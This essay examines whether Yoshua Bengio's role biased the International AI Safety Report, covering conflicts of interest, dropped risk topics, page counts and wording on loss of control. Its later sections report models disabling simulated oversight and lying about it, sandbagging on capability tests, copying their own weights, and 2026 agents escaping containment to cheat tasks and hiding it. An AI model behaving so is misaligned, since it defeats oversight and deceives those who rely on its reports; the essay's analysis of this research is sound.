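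Bengio listed 14 companies as reviewers in January 2025, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The number rose to 18 in 2026, when OpenAI joined. Civil society reviewers, a category that includes university centres and think tanks, increased from 19 to 30.

Companies know things about their own systems that outsiders cannot easily find out, and they can correct technical mistakes. They also have a stake in what the report concludes about their safeguards, though it is hard to predict which way they would try to influence it. A company might want its models to look safe to customers, but it might also want them to look powerful to investors, or favour strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford. The companies only review drafts, and the writers can reject their comments.

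Some of the civil society reviewers had a different interest in the report, because their own colleagues had helped to write it. In 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, SaferAI, the Carnegie Endowment and the Alan Turing Institute each reviewed the draft and had someone on the writing team. These organisations could well have found real mistakes despite that connection.

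### Declarations of interest

Under paragraph 7 of the 2024 rules, reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The three main editions give names and affiliations in their contributor lists, but not funding, shareholdings, paid advisory work or previous employers. There appears to be no public register of interests elsewhere.

The UK government (2025) said that the January 2025 edition followed the principles and procedures. This may be true if an affiliation counts as an interest. Affiliations do give some information. The 2026 edition lists LawZero among Bengio's affiliations, and the first two editions note which advisers later changed jobs, such as Pascale Fung, who contributed before she went to Meta.

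But readers would have to find out for themselves who funds LawZero. They learn almost nothing from the word "Independent" beside Clare's name, and they cannot tell from an academic's affiliation who funds the research. The secretariat may have collected fuller declarations in private, but readers could use them to judge the contributors' interests only if they were published, which would add perhaps a page or two at the back. Ahmed's reporting on the UN panel's links to donors suggests that journalists will look for such connections anyway.

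The sceptics should make the same declarations. Kapoor and Narayanan's reputations depend partly on their argument that people exaggerate what AI can do, and Bengio's depends partly on his warnings, so any of them could find it painful to be wrong.

### The charge of a funded network

The broadest accusation concerns the movement behind the warnings more than Bengio himself. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), published in the Canadian business publication The Logic less than a month after Bengio's appointment, described the open letters on AI risk as part of a "coordinated and well-funded global effort" to persuade policymakers and the public. Many of the people involved had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety had received money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the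 Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Brownell, Open Philanthropy also paid for technology fellows in the US Senate, and most of the organisations behind the Bletchley summit had links to effective altruism.

Richard Sutton, another pioneer of AI, told her that Bengio had personally asked him to sign the pause letter. Sutton refused. He thought the campaigners were "using all the levers to generate fear" and said he had looked for an argument in their books and found none. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, believed the available money was influencing what junior researchers chose to study.

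Bengio replied that his work on the letters was essential to protect democracy and humanity from AI's "immediate and potential threats". He said he was not affiliated with either organisation and did not consider himself an effective altruist. He did not directly answer when asked whether the movement's ideas had influenced him. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said the institute had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and had no affiliation with effective altruism. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, a Canadian campaigner who had received grants linked to the movement, thought it fair to question people's motives but described the effective altruists he had met as mostly "well-meaning nerds".

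A warning can be true even when the people behind it are coordinated and well funded, as campaigns for vaccines and against smoking have been. Sutton's objection is more serious because it is about the arguments themselves, but readers can assess those without knowing who paid for them.

The Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) both helped to fund LawZero in 2025, so Bengio can also no longer claim the same distance from these organisations as he did in his 2023 reply. That reply may have been entirely candid, and a grant does not make him a member of either organisation.

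Coefficient Giving has also funded the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research and the forecasting group Epoch AI, all of which had staff among the 2026 writers. The money could have affected the report without changing anyone's mind. When a grantmaker funds people who already worry about extreme risks, more of them can study the subject full-time. When a chair then looks for specialists in those risks, many of the best-qualified candidates will have had the same funder. This would be true even if the chair had no opinion about extinction, so it is a partial alternative to the theory that Bengio packed the writing team. To correct for it, a chair would have to recruit more writers from other fields, as Bengio did when choosing his senior advisers.

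## Which risks the report covers and how much space each gets

If Bengio's opinions skewed the report, the choice of topics is a likely place to find it, and readers can check that choice without technical knowledge. The interim report and the January 2025 edition covered the same thirteen risks. For the February 2026 edition, Bengio and his co-writers dropped six and added one, risks to human autonomy. The six include bias, privacy and environmental damage, which many critics of the extinction debate want governments to take more seriously.

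### Thirteen risks, then eight

The table shows how many pages each edition gives to each risk. Each count covers the pages from the start of one section to the start of the next, based on the page numbers in the contents. A dash means the risk has no section of its own.

| Risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content, scams and other crime | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation of people's opinions | 2 | 5 | 7 |
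| Cyberattacks | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Unreliable systems | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Effects on jobs | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | – | – | 7 |
| Bias | 2 | 8 | – |
| Global AI divide | 1 | 4 | – |
| Market concentration | 2, with environment | 5 | – |
| Environment | counted above | 11 | – |
| Privacy | 1 | 5 | – |
| Copyright | 2 | 5 | – |
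| **All risks** | **22** | **87** | **51** |
| **Loss of control as a share** | **14%** | **11%** | **16%** |

The totals leave out the interim report's five pages on general causes of risk and the sections on open models, which take up eight pages in the 2025 report and six in the 2026 report. If these pages were included, loss of control would make up about 11% of the total in the interim report, 11% in 2025 and 14% in 2026.

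In his note to the interim report, Bengio promised more on the environment and on the AI divide. The environment section then grew from at most two pages to eleven in the January 2025 edition, where it was the longest risk section, one page longer than the section on loss of control. A chair who wanted readers to worry mainly about extinction would have had little reason to allow that. The section on the AI divide grew only as fast as the rest of the report and stayed at about 5% of the risk pages.

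### Has loss of control gained ground?

The 2026 figures look more suspicious. The section on loss of control grew from 11% of the risk pages to 16% and became the longest risk section, though only by one page. Four other sections have seven pages each.

Loss of control's share rose only because the report dropped other topics. Without the six sections that were later dropped, the 2025 edition would have given loss of control ten of 49 pages, or 20%. The next edition cut it to eight pages and added seven on human autonomy. Among the seven risks that all three editions cover, loss of control's share of the space fell from 21% to 20% to 18%. The share for jobs fell from 21% to 11%, while the share for cyberattacks more than doubled.

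This calculation compares only the topics Bengio kept, so it would miss a preference for loss of control if he dropped the six topics because he thought them less important. Still, the cuts gave him plenty of room to expand the section on loss of control, and it shrank instead.

Page counts are also a crude measure. Sections often start partway down a page, and in a document as short as the interim report, a one-page difference in the count could put loss of control's share as low as 9% or as high as 18%. The difference between 14% in 2024 and 16% in 2026 is therefore too small to be meaningful. The editions differ in layout, and large charts take up space without adding much argument.

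A page count also doesn't show how the report treats a risk. Eight pages might explain why a danger is remote, and one alarming line in the executive summary will reach more ministers than all eight. Risks also come up outside their own sections. The 2026 report mentions in its section on manipulation that persuasive AI systems could use their skill to evade oversight. Much of its fifty-page chapter on risk management covers tests and safeguards that apply to several risks.

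There is also no agreed benchmark for these shares. An expert who thinks space should follow likelihood and finds loss of control implausible would give it a paragraph, while one who thinks space should follow the size of the possible harm and fears extinction could justify half the report. A share of 11% to 16% is a compromise that neither would choose, and it does not look extreme.

### Market concentration and the AI divide

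Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the narrower scope in a footnote, writing that the 2025 edition also addressed issues "such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The footnote omits the other two dropped sections, on market concentration and the global AI divide. The words "such as" make it accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that only four topics were dropped.

Parts of both sections appear elsewhere in the 2026 report. The 2025 section on market concentration also covered single points of failure, meaning faults that spread widely because many organisations rely on the same system. In 2026 this topic is one of ten challenges for policymakers in the chapter on risk management. The 2026 report explains that a few models, mostly from the United States and China, underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one flaw could cause problems in all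 of them at once.

The report later dropped most of its economic analysis. The January 2025 edition had explained why a few companies dominate the market. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a big company can spread that cost over more customers and use their data to help train the next model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together controlled 67% of cloud computing. The January 2025 edition also warned that a few companies or governments could use general-purpose AI for manipulation, censorship and control.

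Bengio's campaign does not easily explain this omission. When he spoke to the UN Security Council in September 2026, he named concentration of power as one of three global threats. A chair who chose topics to match his own worries would probably have kept a section on it. This is only modest evidence in his favour, because the speech came seven months after the 2026 edition and power can concentrate in governments as well as companies.

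Oddly, in one of the edition's forewords, Ashwini Vaishnaw lists concentration of power among the subjects the edition reviews. Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible for information technology, was writing as a representative of the next summit's host country. He may have been thinking of an earlier outline, or of the passages on dependence on a few models.

Less remains of the 2025 section on the AI divide. The 2026 section on jobs has a paragraph on inequality within and between countries, which cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. The 2026 report also compares rates of AI use, from over half of working-age adults in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 10% in many poorer countries. These passages cover who uses AI and who gains from it, whereas the 2025 section covered who can build it, including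 access to computing power, university courses and skilled researchers.

It also described "ghost work", the mostly hidden labour of people who prepare and label training data, often in poorer countries. Many of these workers have little job security, and some have to look at graphic material that can cause lasting psychological harm. These harms from producing general-purpose AI are documented, but they have no obvious place in the 2026 edition's list of risks.

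### Dropped topics and present harms

The 2026 edition covers some present harms, although it left out bias and privacy in favour of "emerging risks". Bengio and colleagues state that some emerging risks are "already materialising".

The first risk section of the International AI Safety Report covers scams, blackmail and sexual deepfakes, which are fake intimate images of real people. The report cites a finding that people mistook AI copies of a voice for the real speaker in 80% of cases. It also cites a study in which warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that participants recognised as such from 10.7% to only 21.6%. In the section on cyberattacks, the report concludes that criminals and state-linked attackers are actively using general-purpose AI.

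The report's section on jobs mainly covers evidence from the past few years. One study found that four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on an online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment. The report's inclusion of both results is some evidence that its chair was not trying to frighten readers.

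Even the new section on human autonomy is largely about the present. It covers AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional relationships with their users, and the loss of skills among people who rely on AI. In one study, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after three months of using an AI tool. The report also cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Based on the report's figure of 700 million weekly users, this would be roughly a million people.

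It is less clear whether present harms overall received a smaller share of the report. In the January 2025 edition, the harms listed as "already well established" were scams, sexual imagery made without consent or depicting children, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. The sections on these harms took up 22 of the 87 risk pages, or 25%. The two sections kept in 2026 take up ten of 51, or 20%. But the 2025 edition classed AI-enabled hacking as a risk for which evidence was only gradually emerging, and by 2026 the evidence was much stronger. If cyberattacks count as a present harm in the 2026 edition, the present-harm share rises to a third.

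A critic could more precisely object that the 2026 edition gives less attention to harms that fall unequally. The dropped sections covered many of these. Language models respond differently to African American English than to standard American English, data centres used over 20% of Ireland's electricity in 2023, and companies train models on the work of writers and artists, often without paying them. Most of the present harms in the 2026 edition, such as scams, cyberattacks and unhealthy attachment to chatbots, can happen to almost anyone. Two exceptions are sexual deepfakes, whose victims are mostly women, and the passage on inequality between countries. A reader could be satisfied with the edition's coverage of present harms and still object that it had dropped most questions of fairness.

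### Why the scope narrowed

Bengio and his co-authors gave several reasons for the change, and Bengio wrote in his foreword that it followed "extensive consultation". He did not say whom he had consulted, what they had advised or whether anyone had objected, so readers cannot tell whether the people consulted shaped the decision or only approved it.

He also argued that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and the introduction makes a similar point about the evidence dilemma. This explains why the report covers loss of control and biological weapons, but it does not fit the full list of topics. Bengio and colleagues kept AI-generated media and cybersecurity, though they describe the evidence on both as robust, but dropped the environment section, which was full of uncertainty. In it, Bengio and his earlier co-writers had cited forecasts for the electricity use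 of American data centres in 2030 that ranged from 270 to 930 terawatt-hours a year. They had also found no established way to predict how a failure in a widely used AI system would spread.

The link to frontier capabilities is a better criterion, but it also leaves a lot of room for judgement. A fairly weak model can be biased or reproduce copyrighted text, which is a reason to leave those subjects out. But a fairly weak model can also run a companion app, and the most powerful models are among the main reasons AI's demand for energy is growing. Somebody had to decide which risks were linked closely enough to frontier capabilities, and Bengio probably still had the final say.

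His argument from the Bletchley mandate is stronger, because the first two editions went well beyond its narrow scope. Bengio said in 2024 that the interim report took "a broad view on AI safety", and he listed subjects from biased and toxic output to loss of control. Even so, Pouget and colleagues described the project that year as narrow by design. The 2026 edition therefore moved back towards what the governments had requested, and it would be unfair to accuse Bengio of abandoning his mandate.

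However, the mandate can be read as covering either the dangers that only the most advanced systems pose or all the dangers that these systems pose. The second reading would include the harm a frontier model does when it gives worse answers to speakers of a minority dialect.

The UK government's February 2024 principles support the second reading. Paragraph 4 says that reports should aim to be "comprehensive" about the risks of the AI systems in scope. The 2025 and 2026 editions both cover general-purpose AI, but the 2026 edition covers fewer of its risks. Paragraph 4 is a general principle and, unlike the rules on the chair's powers, was not limited to the first two editions. Unless someone has revised it, the 2026 edition seems to depart from it. Bengio could reply that a thorough account of eight risks serves readers better than a hurried one of thirteen. He may be right, but that is a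 reason to change the principle rather than depart from it.

The remaining reason is that a narrower report complements other work, particularly that of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The UK government had already described the report as a complement to work by the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, when it announced the report in 2023, yet the first two editions still covered bias and copyright.

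The UN General Assembly set up the panel on 26 August 2025, after planning for the 2026 edition had ended in July. The planners could have anticipated it, since the UN had been working towards such a body for some time. But the panel's preliminary report did not appear until 1 July 2026, so for the five months after the 2026 edition came out, governments could not get an up-to-date international assessment of AI's environmental effects from either project.

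The UN panel's preliminary report later covered much of what Bengio's report had left out. Its seven areas include environmental effects, human rights, democracy and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). They also include the economy and personal autonomy, which Bengio had kept in his report, so a wish to avoid duplication cannot explain all of his choices.

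The two projects also overlap on loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made it the subject of its first thematic brief, in September 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer was an obvious reason to choose it. But Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so governments now receive assessments of loss of control from two international bodies that he chairs or co-chairs. If the narrower scope was meant to divide the work between them, it has done so better for the environment than for loss of control, the subject on which Bengio's neutrality is most in doubt.

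### Who has complained

Surprisingly few people seem to have criticised the report's choice of topics directly, though similar complaints about other warnings of AI risk are common. In March 2023, before the report existed, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that the pause letter, which Bengio had signed, dwelt on imagined future dangers and ignored the harm that companies were already doing with AI.

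A passage in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) comes closest to a direct complaint about the 2026 edition. The article points out that the 2025 edition covered discrimination in more detail, while the 2026 edition touched on it "only briefly". It also contrasts the 2025 edition's support for involving many different groups in efforts to reduce bias with the 2026 edition's emphasis on open models as a way for more of the world to take part. It does not blame Bengio or call the report biased.

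The same article lists the environment among the threats that the 2026 edition covers, although the footnote names environmental impacts as an omission. If a specialist publication could miss the footnote, many other readers probably did too. So the lack of complaints may mean that few people noticed the change, rather than that they approved of it.

In 2024, Ireland's panel nominee objected that some topics were missing. No contributor seems to have objected publicly to the 2026 cuts, though several of the specialists with the most reason to object had left the writing team by then.

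Nobody prominent seems to have accused the report of neglecting poorer countries, but two ministers came close to raising the issue in their forewords. In the interim report, Lee Jong-Ho of South Korea hoped for ways of reducing risk that would suit both developed and developing countries. In the 2026 report, Vaishnaw wrote that safety was closely tied to inclusion for India and the Global South, and he called for fair access to computing power and data. The 2025 edition had examined such access in the section that Bengio and his co-writers removed for 2026. Vaishnaw's foreword is otherwise warm, and he was unlikely to use it to complain when India was about to present the report at its own summit.

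Defenders of the narrower scope have some good replies. Bengio and colleagues warn that risks may take different forms in different countries. They also discuss the value of open models to people with fewer resources, and Computer Weekly quotes their concern that communities in poorer regions could miss out on AI's benefits without them. The main text is about a third shorter than in 2025, so a busy official is more likely to read it. The UN panel may also be better placed to cover the AI divide, because it reports to every member state, including many poor countries that have no nominee on Bengio's panel.

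These replies defend the current division of labour fairly convincingly. They do less to justify how Bengio and his co-writers made the decision, because the team published no account of the consultation and mentioned only four of the six lost sections.

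## How the report describes loss of control

Loss of control is central to many of Bengio's public warnings, so any influence he has on the report's wording should be easiest to find there. All three main editions have a section on it, and the First Key Update has a short passage. Between 2024 and 2026, Bengio and his co-writers made the definition more severe and added extinction as a possible outcome, but they also stopped reporting that some experts think loss of control is likely.

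| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Society can "no longer meaningfully constrain" some AI agents | AI operates outside anyone's control, with "no clear path" to regaining it | Regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" |
| Current systems | Risk "appears negligible" | No "meaningful risk" of active loss of control | "Early signs" of relevant capabilities, but not enough |
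| Experts' views of likelihood | Implausible, likely or "low-likelihood" | Implausible, likely or "modest-likelihood" | Implausible, or "sufficiently likely" to merit attention |
| Worst outcome described | Catastrophic harm to humans | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity |

### The interim report

The interim report used the phrase "highly contentious" three times in its three-page section on loss of control. According to the report, some experts found loss of control implausible, others found it likely, and a third group thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The report added that researchers had no agreed method for assessing the likelihood, and that scientists' opinions could not replace research.

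The International AI Safety Report gave evidence both for and against the risk of losing control of AI. Some mathematical models suggest that many AI agents with advanced planning abilities would gather resources and resist shutdown, because an agent cannot reach its goal once it is switched off. However, most of these models assume that the agent's goal is random, whereas developers can influence what their systems pursue. In a few case studies, AI systems had learned without prompting to create false beliefs in others because this helped them achieve a goal. But some newer and more capable systems had been easier to control, thanks to better tools for training and oversight. The report also noted that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

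The International AI Safety Report cites the 2023 extinction statement as a sign of researchers' concern, but notes that it does not explicitly refer to loss of control. This is correct, since the statement is a single sentence that gives no route to extinction. The caveat is hard to explain as the work of a biased chair, because it weakens one of the best-known pieces of support for Bengio's own position and he could easily have left it out.

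### What changed in January 2025

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published eight months later, dropped the caveat and stated that loss of control "was among the concerns" that had led people to sign the statement. This is probably true, since Bengio, Hinton and other prominent signatories had talked publicly about losing control of AI. But the statement had not changed and the report cited no survey of the signatories, so new evidence does not explain the revision.

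The same goes for the change from "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" in the description of the middle group of experts. The writers cited no evidence that these experts had raised their estimates. "Modest" may just have seemed a better word, but it makes the risk sound somewhat larger.

The most important addition in the 2025 edition was extinction, which the interim report had mentioned in this section only when quoting the 2023 statement. The 2025 edition states that some experts "give credence" to outcomes as severe as "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". Bengio, Hinton and others had used almost exactly this phrase in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), the version of their warning that *Science* published in the same month as the interim report. Mindermann, the report's scientific lead at the time, co-wrote the paper.

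This match suggests that the wording came from Bengio's circle, though it doesn't show that he added it himself. The attribution to "some experts" is accurate, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the chair was one of them. A ten-page account of a risk would normally include the worst outcome that serious researchers discuss, so a different chair might well have mentioned extinction too, and its omission in 2024 is arguably stranger than its addition in 2025.

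Other changes did follow new evidence. OpenAI had released o1, a model that works through problems step by step, and had commissioned an outside organisation to test it. The testers reported that o1 had the basic capabilities needed for simple "scheming", meaning achieving goals by evading human oversight. Bengio and his co-writers called overall progress towards such capabilities "modest". They also described an experiment in which feedback from people who had too little time to check an AI system's summaries of texts led it to produce more convincing but less true summaries, some with invented quotations.

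The 2025 edition was also the most thorough about reasons for doubt. It repeated the comparison with computer viruses and acknowledged that researchers had described the path from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". It called the evidence mixed on whether more capable systems would be harder to align with people's intentions, and noted that training with human feedback had greatly reduced some kinds of bad behaviour. It also came closer to a forecast than any other edition. It stated that nobody could rule out systems becoming capable enough for loss of control within several years if AI progress was extremely rapid, but that this was unlikely if progress was slower.

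### The Key Updates and the 2026 edition

In the First Key Update, published in October 2025, Bengio and his co-writers discussed loss of control under the heading "Monitoring and controllability" and did not mention extinction. They described a "small number" of demonstrations in which models seemed to recognise that they were being tested and produced misleading results. This could make it harder to predict how the models would behave in use, and so raise the risk of losing control of them. But the writers stressed that most of the evidence came from laboratories, and cited other research that found these abilities were not yet good enough to cause harm.

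The Second Key Update, which the UK government published a month later, is mainly about safeguards. It covers research on keeping human control over more autonomous systems, but it warns of important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported considerably more experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous capabilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) to new servers.

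The writers were careful about what these experiments showed. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, so they could not yet spread on their own. Models also lost track of longer tasks, and when they misbehaved, they usually failed in basic ways or people caught them. Bengio and colleagues also cited a paper by Christopher Summerfield and others at the UK's AI Security Institute, which compared research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Summerfield's group argued that researchers in both fields relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits. The 2026 edition reduces this to a remark that better methods are needed, so readers cannot tell how sharp the criticism was.

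It also leaves out several of the earlier reasons for doubt, including the comparison with computer viruses and the forecast that made the danger depend on extremely rapid progress. The writers dropped both the mathematical models and the discussion of their limitations, which removed an argument for concern as well as the objections to it. But they left out the evidence that human feedback had made some systems better behaved, while keeping the claim that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in their training. Two of the three works they cited for that claim date from 2022 and 2023, so new research doesn't obviously explain the change in balance. Lack of space may explain it, since the section was two pages shorter.

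Both earlier editions described a group of experts who thought loss of control was likely. The 2026 edition also omits this group, which makes the text milder. It describes only two groups, one that finds such scenarios implausible and one that finds them likely enough to merit attention given how severe they could be. The second group could include people who put the chance at 2% and people who put it at 80%.

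The new definition may explain this change. Some experts might expect people to lose control of an AI system for a while, but not expect regaining control to be extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues also cited a new survey, which found that experts fall roughly into two camps. Either would be a reasonable basis for the change, but they did not explain it. A chair who wanted to frighten readers would have had little reason to remove the most worried group.

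### Whose work the 2026 edition cites

Bengio is the first author of four of the more than sixty works cited in the 2026 section on loss of control, which is not excessive for someone who has written so much on the subject. One of the citations is more awkward, though. Among possible ways of reducing the risk, Bengio and colleagues describe research on separating an AI system's ability to predict from its ability to act, to build systems that are "trustworthy by design". The only source is Bengio's own proposal for Scientist AI, the system LawZero is developing. The passage names neither Bengio nor LawZero, so readers would have to look up the reference to discover that the chair has a stake in the idea. The passage is only a few lines long, and one more clause would have disclosed this.

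The sources for the two sides are also uneven. Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible, including Bengio's paper in *Science*, and four for the view that it is implausible. Two of the four survey or analyse sceptical arguments rather than simply defending them. Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, co-wrote one, and Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, co-wrote the other. The remaining two, from journals of AI ethics and medical ethics, criticise talk about existential risk.

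None of the four is by LeCun, the best-known technical sceptic, or by Narayanan and Kapoor, whose 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued that people could keep control of AI through measures such as audits, monitoring and limits on what systems can access. Bengio and colleagues do mention the argument that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour, but a reader who followed the references would find a weaker case for it than its best advocates have made. Bengio may have had no part in choosing the references, and sceptics often publish their arguments in essays and interviews, which a scientific report is less likely to cite.

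### How far the text is from Bengio's own statements

Bengio and his co-authors published the *Science* paper in the same month as the interim report. They warned that without enough caution, "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems". In the interim report, he and a different group of co-writers called such scenarios "hypothetical" and gave at least as much space to reasons for doubt. The two texts don't contradict each other, because the *Science* paper was also about future systems. But readers would probably conclude from the paper that governments should act quickly, and might conclude from the interim report that researchers should investigate.

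A similar gap between the report and Bengio's own statements appeared in early 2025. The full report, published in January, described three groups of experts and mixed evidence. In February, Bengio and others published their paper on Scientist AI, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose title has no qualifier such as "may" or "some experts believe". The gap was widest in October, when his warning about extinction appeared shortly before a Key Update that didn't use the word "extinction". It narrowed in January 2026, when he became more optimistic.

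Some of the distance between Bengio and the report comes from what he thinks people should do about a risk, rather than how large he thinks it is. In October 2025, he told *The Wall Street Journal* that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Someone who believes this can accept the cautious wording of every edition and still be alarmed. In July 2023, he had told Australia's ABC that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. "Modest-likelihood" describes that estimate fairly, and better than "low-likelihood" does, so the 2025 edition's change of adjective may have moved the middle group closer to Bengio's position, although nothing shows that he asked for it.

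### What researchers think

No edition gives a figure for how many experts hold each view of loss of control. The 2026 edition cites two surveys on the question but reports none of their results, although the larger one had been public since January 2024, four months before the interim report.

For that survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of them, 2,778 people, replied in autumn 2023. Different groups received differently worded questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

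| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

The first two medians are inconsistent. If people's inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused it too, so the second outcome cannot be more likely than the first. Yet the median doubled from 5% to 10% when the question mentioned control, probably because naming a specific way for things to go wrong made the danger easier to imagine. The researchers' estimates are therefore quite rough, and the difference between the two medians is not a precise finding.

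The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Bengio's estimate of 20% was well above the median but close to the mean, which suggests that he is more worried than most of his field but not an outlier.

The low response rate is a serious weakness, because people who worry about AI may have been keener to answer, which would make the results too high. Publishing at a leading conference also doesn't make someone good at forecasting the distant future. The questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but not the likelihood of loss of control itself. The survey is also three years old, and opinions may have changed a lot since.

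Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about safety for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk?* (2025), the newer of the two surveys cited in 2026. He found that they tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. However, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek things like resources and self-preservation. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. With such a small sample, the percentages are rough estimates at best.

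### How "experts disagree" can mislead

If a newspaper reported that some engineers expect a dam to burst and others do not, the statement would be true whether one engineer in a hundred expected it or 99 did, but people living below the dam would want to know how many did.

A reader of the interim report who knew little about the subject could also easily have imagined three groups of equal size, with a third of experts thinking loss of control likely. The survey by Grace and colleagues suggests that a third is far too many, at least if loss of control has to end in extinction or something similar. The typical researcher belonged in the middle group, which thought the risk low but worth attention. In this respect the wording made loss of control seem more likely than most researchers believed.

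But elsewhere in the same section, Bengio and his co-writers attributed the view that loss of control "deserves consideration" to "a subset of researchers". If Field's 78% is even roughly right, most experts accept something close to this view, and "a subset" makes them sound like a fringe. The 2026 edition has a milder form of the same problem. It contrasts "some experts" who find loss of control implausible with "others" who think it merits attention, but doesn't indicate which group is larger, though the surveys suggest it is the second.

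The hedging therefore exaggerates how many experts expect disaster and understates how many think the possibility is worth taking seriously. Neither error consistently favours Bengio. The simplest remedy would be to include the survey results and their weaknesses, in about three sentences. The writers may have left them out because a 15% response rate looked embarrassing beside their other evidence. But "some" and "others" are also claims about what experts believe, and readers can check them less easily than a weak survey.

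### Too alarmist or too cautious?

Ciarán Seoighe objected to the tone of the whole interim report, not to the section on loss of control in particular.

*Talking Existential Risk into Being* (2024), by Salla Westerstrand, Rauli Westerstrand and Jani Koskinen, makes a broader criticism that applies more directly to loss of control. The paper, one of the four sceptical works cited in the 2026 edition, argues that the case for extinction by AI falls short of scientific standards but has still gained influence in government and industry. The paper is not about the report, but if its argument is right, the report's eight pages on loss of control give the idea more credibility than it deserves, whatever their caveats, because some thirty governments back the report. An official who sees loss of control listed beside cyberattacks may assume that the evidence for the two is similar.

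Including loss of control in the report was a judgement, but leaving it out would also have been one, and harder to defend. The governments at Bletchley had named issues of control among their concerns, and a large share of AI researchers think the worst outcomes have at least a 10% chance. A report on the science can hardly ignore a question that so many scientists take seriously. All three editions explain in some detail how weak the evidence is. The objection to including the subject is stronger against the 2026 edition, which cuts some of the reasons for doubt given in the earlier ones.

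The opposite complaint is that such careful wording makes a serious danger sound like an academic dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. To someone who holds that view, "merit attention" is far too weak. Yudkowsky and Soares do not appear to have criticised the report itself, and most of the surveyed researchers think such an outcome is far less likely than they do.

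A more moderate version of the complaint, which doesn't depend on their argument, is that disagreement among experts is itself a reason for concern when the possible harm is severe. If half the engineers who had inspected a plane thought it had a 10% chance of crashing, few people would board it, even if the other engineers disagreed. But this argument is about how to act, and the governments had asked for a report without policy recommendations. It also depends on the estimates having a sound basis. Engineers can base theirs on records of thousands of flights, but AI researchers have no past cases of extinction to learn from.

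The report could give loss of control too many pages and still describe it too timidly, so drawing both complaints does not make it balanced. But the people who object to the hedging are further from the middle of expert opinion than the report's hedged wording is.

### Whether the events of 2026 bear out the wording

The break-in at Hugging Face happened five months after the report's latest edition. Bengio told the UN Security Council that the AI agents had "escaped their individual containment" to cheat on their tasks and had altered their answers to hide it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but it did not predict severe loss of control.

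Some of the February 2026 wording held up well. Bengio and colleagues had named essentially the same three conditions for loss of control that the UN panel later found together in the July incident. They had also warned that models were getting better at recognising tests and finding loopholes in them. They were right that the systems of the time could not cause an irreversible loss of control, and the incident does not contradict this, since people stopped the agents.

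Other passages were soon out of date. The report said the relevant behaviour had been found only in "rudimentary forms" and in laboratories, and one heading stated that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". Within months, agents had carried out a coordinated attack on another company's real systems. The report also described the danger as depending on where people deployed AI systems, but these agents were still under evaluation. A reader who relied on the February text would probably have been surprised by what had happened by July.

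The report's evidence ended in December 2025, so it would be unfair to blame its writers for missing later events. Those events still bear on the question of bias, because they made the report's account of loss of control look too calm. If Bengio had pushed the text beyond the evidence, later events would more likely have made it look exaggerated.

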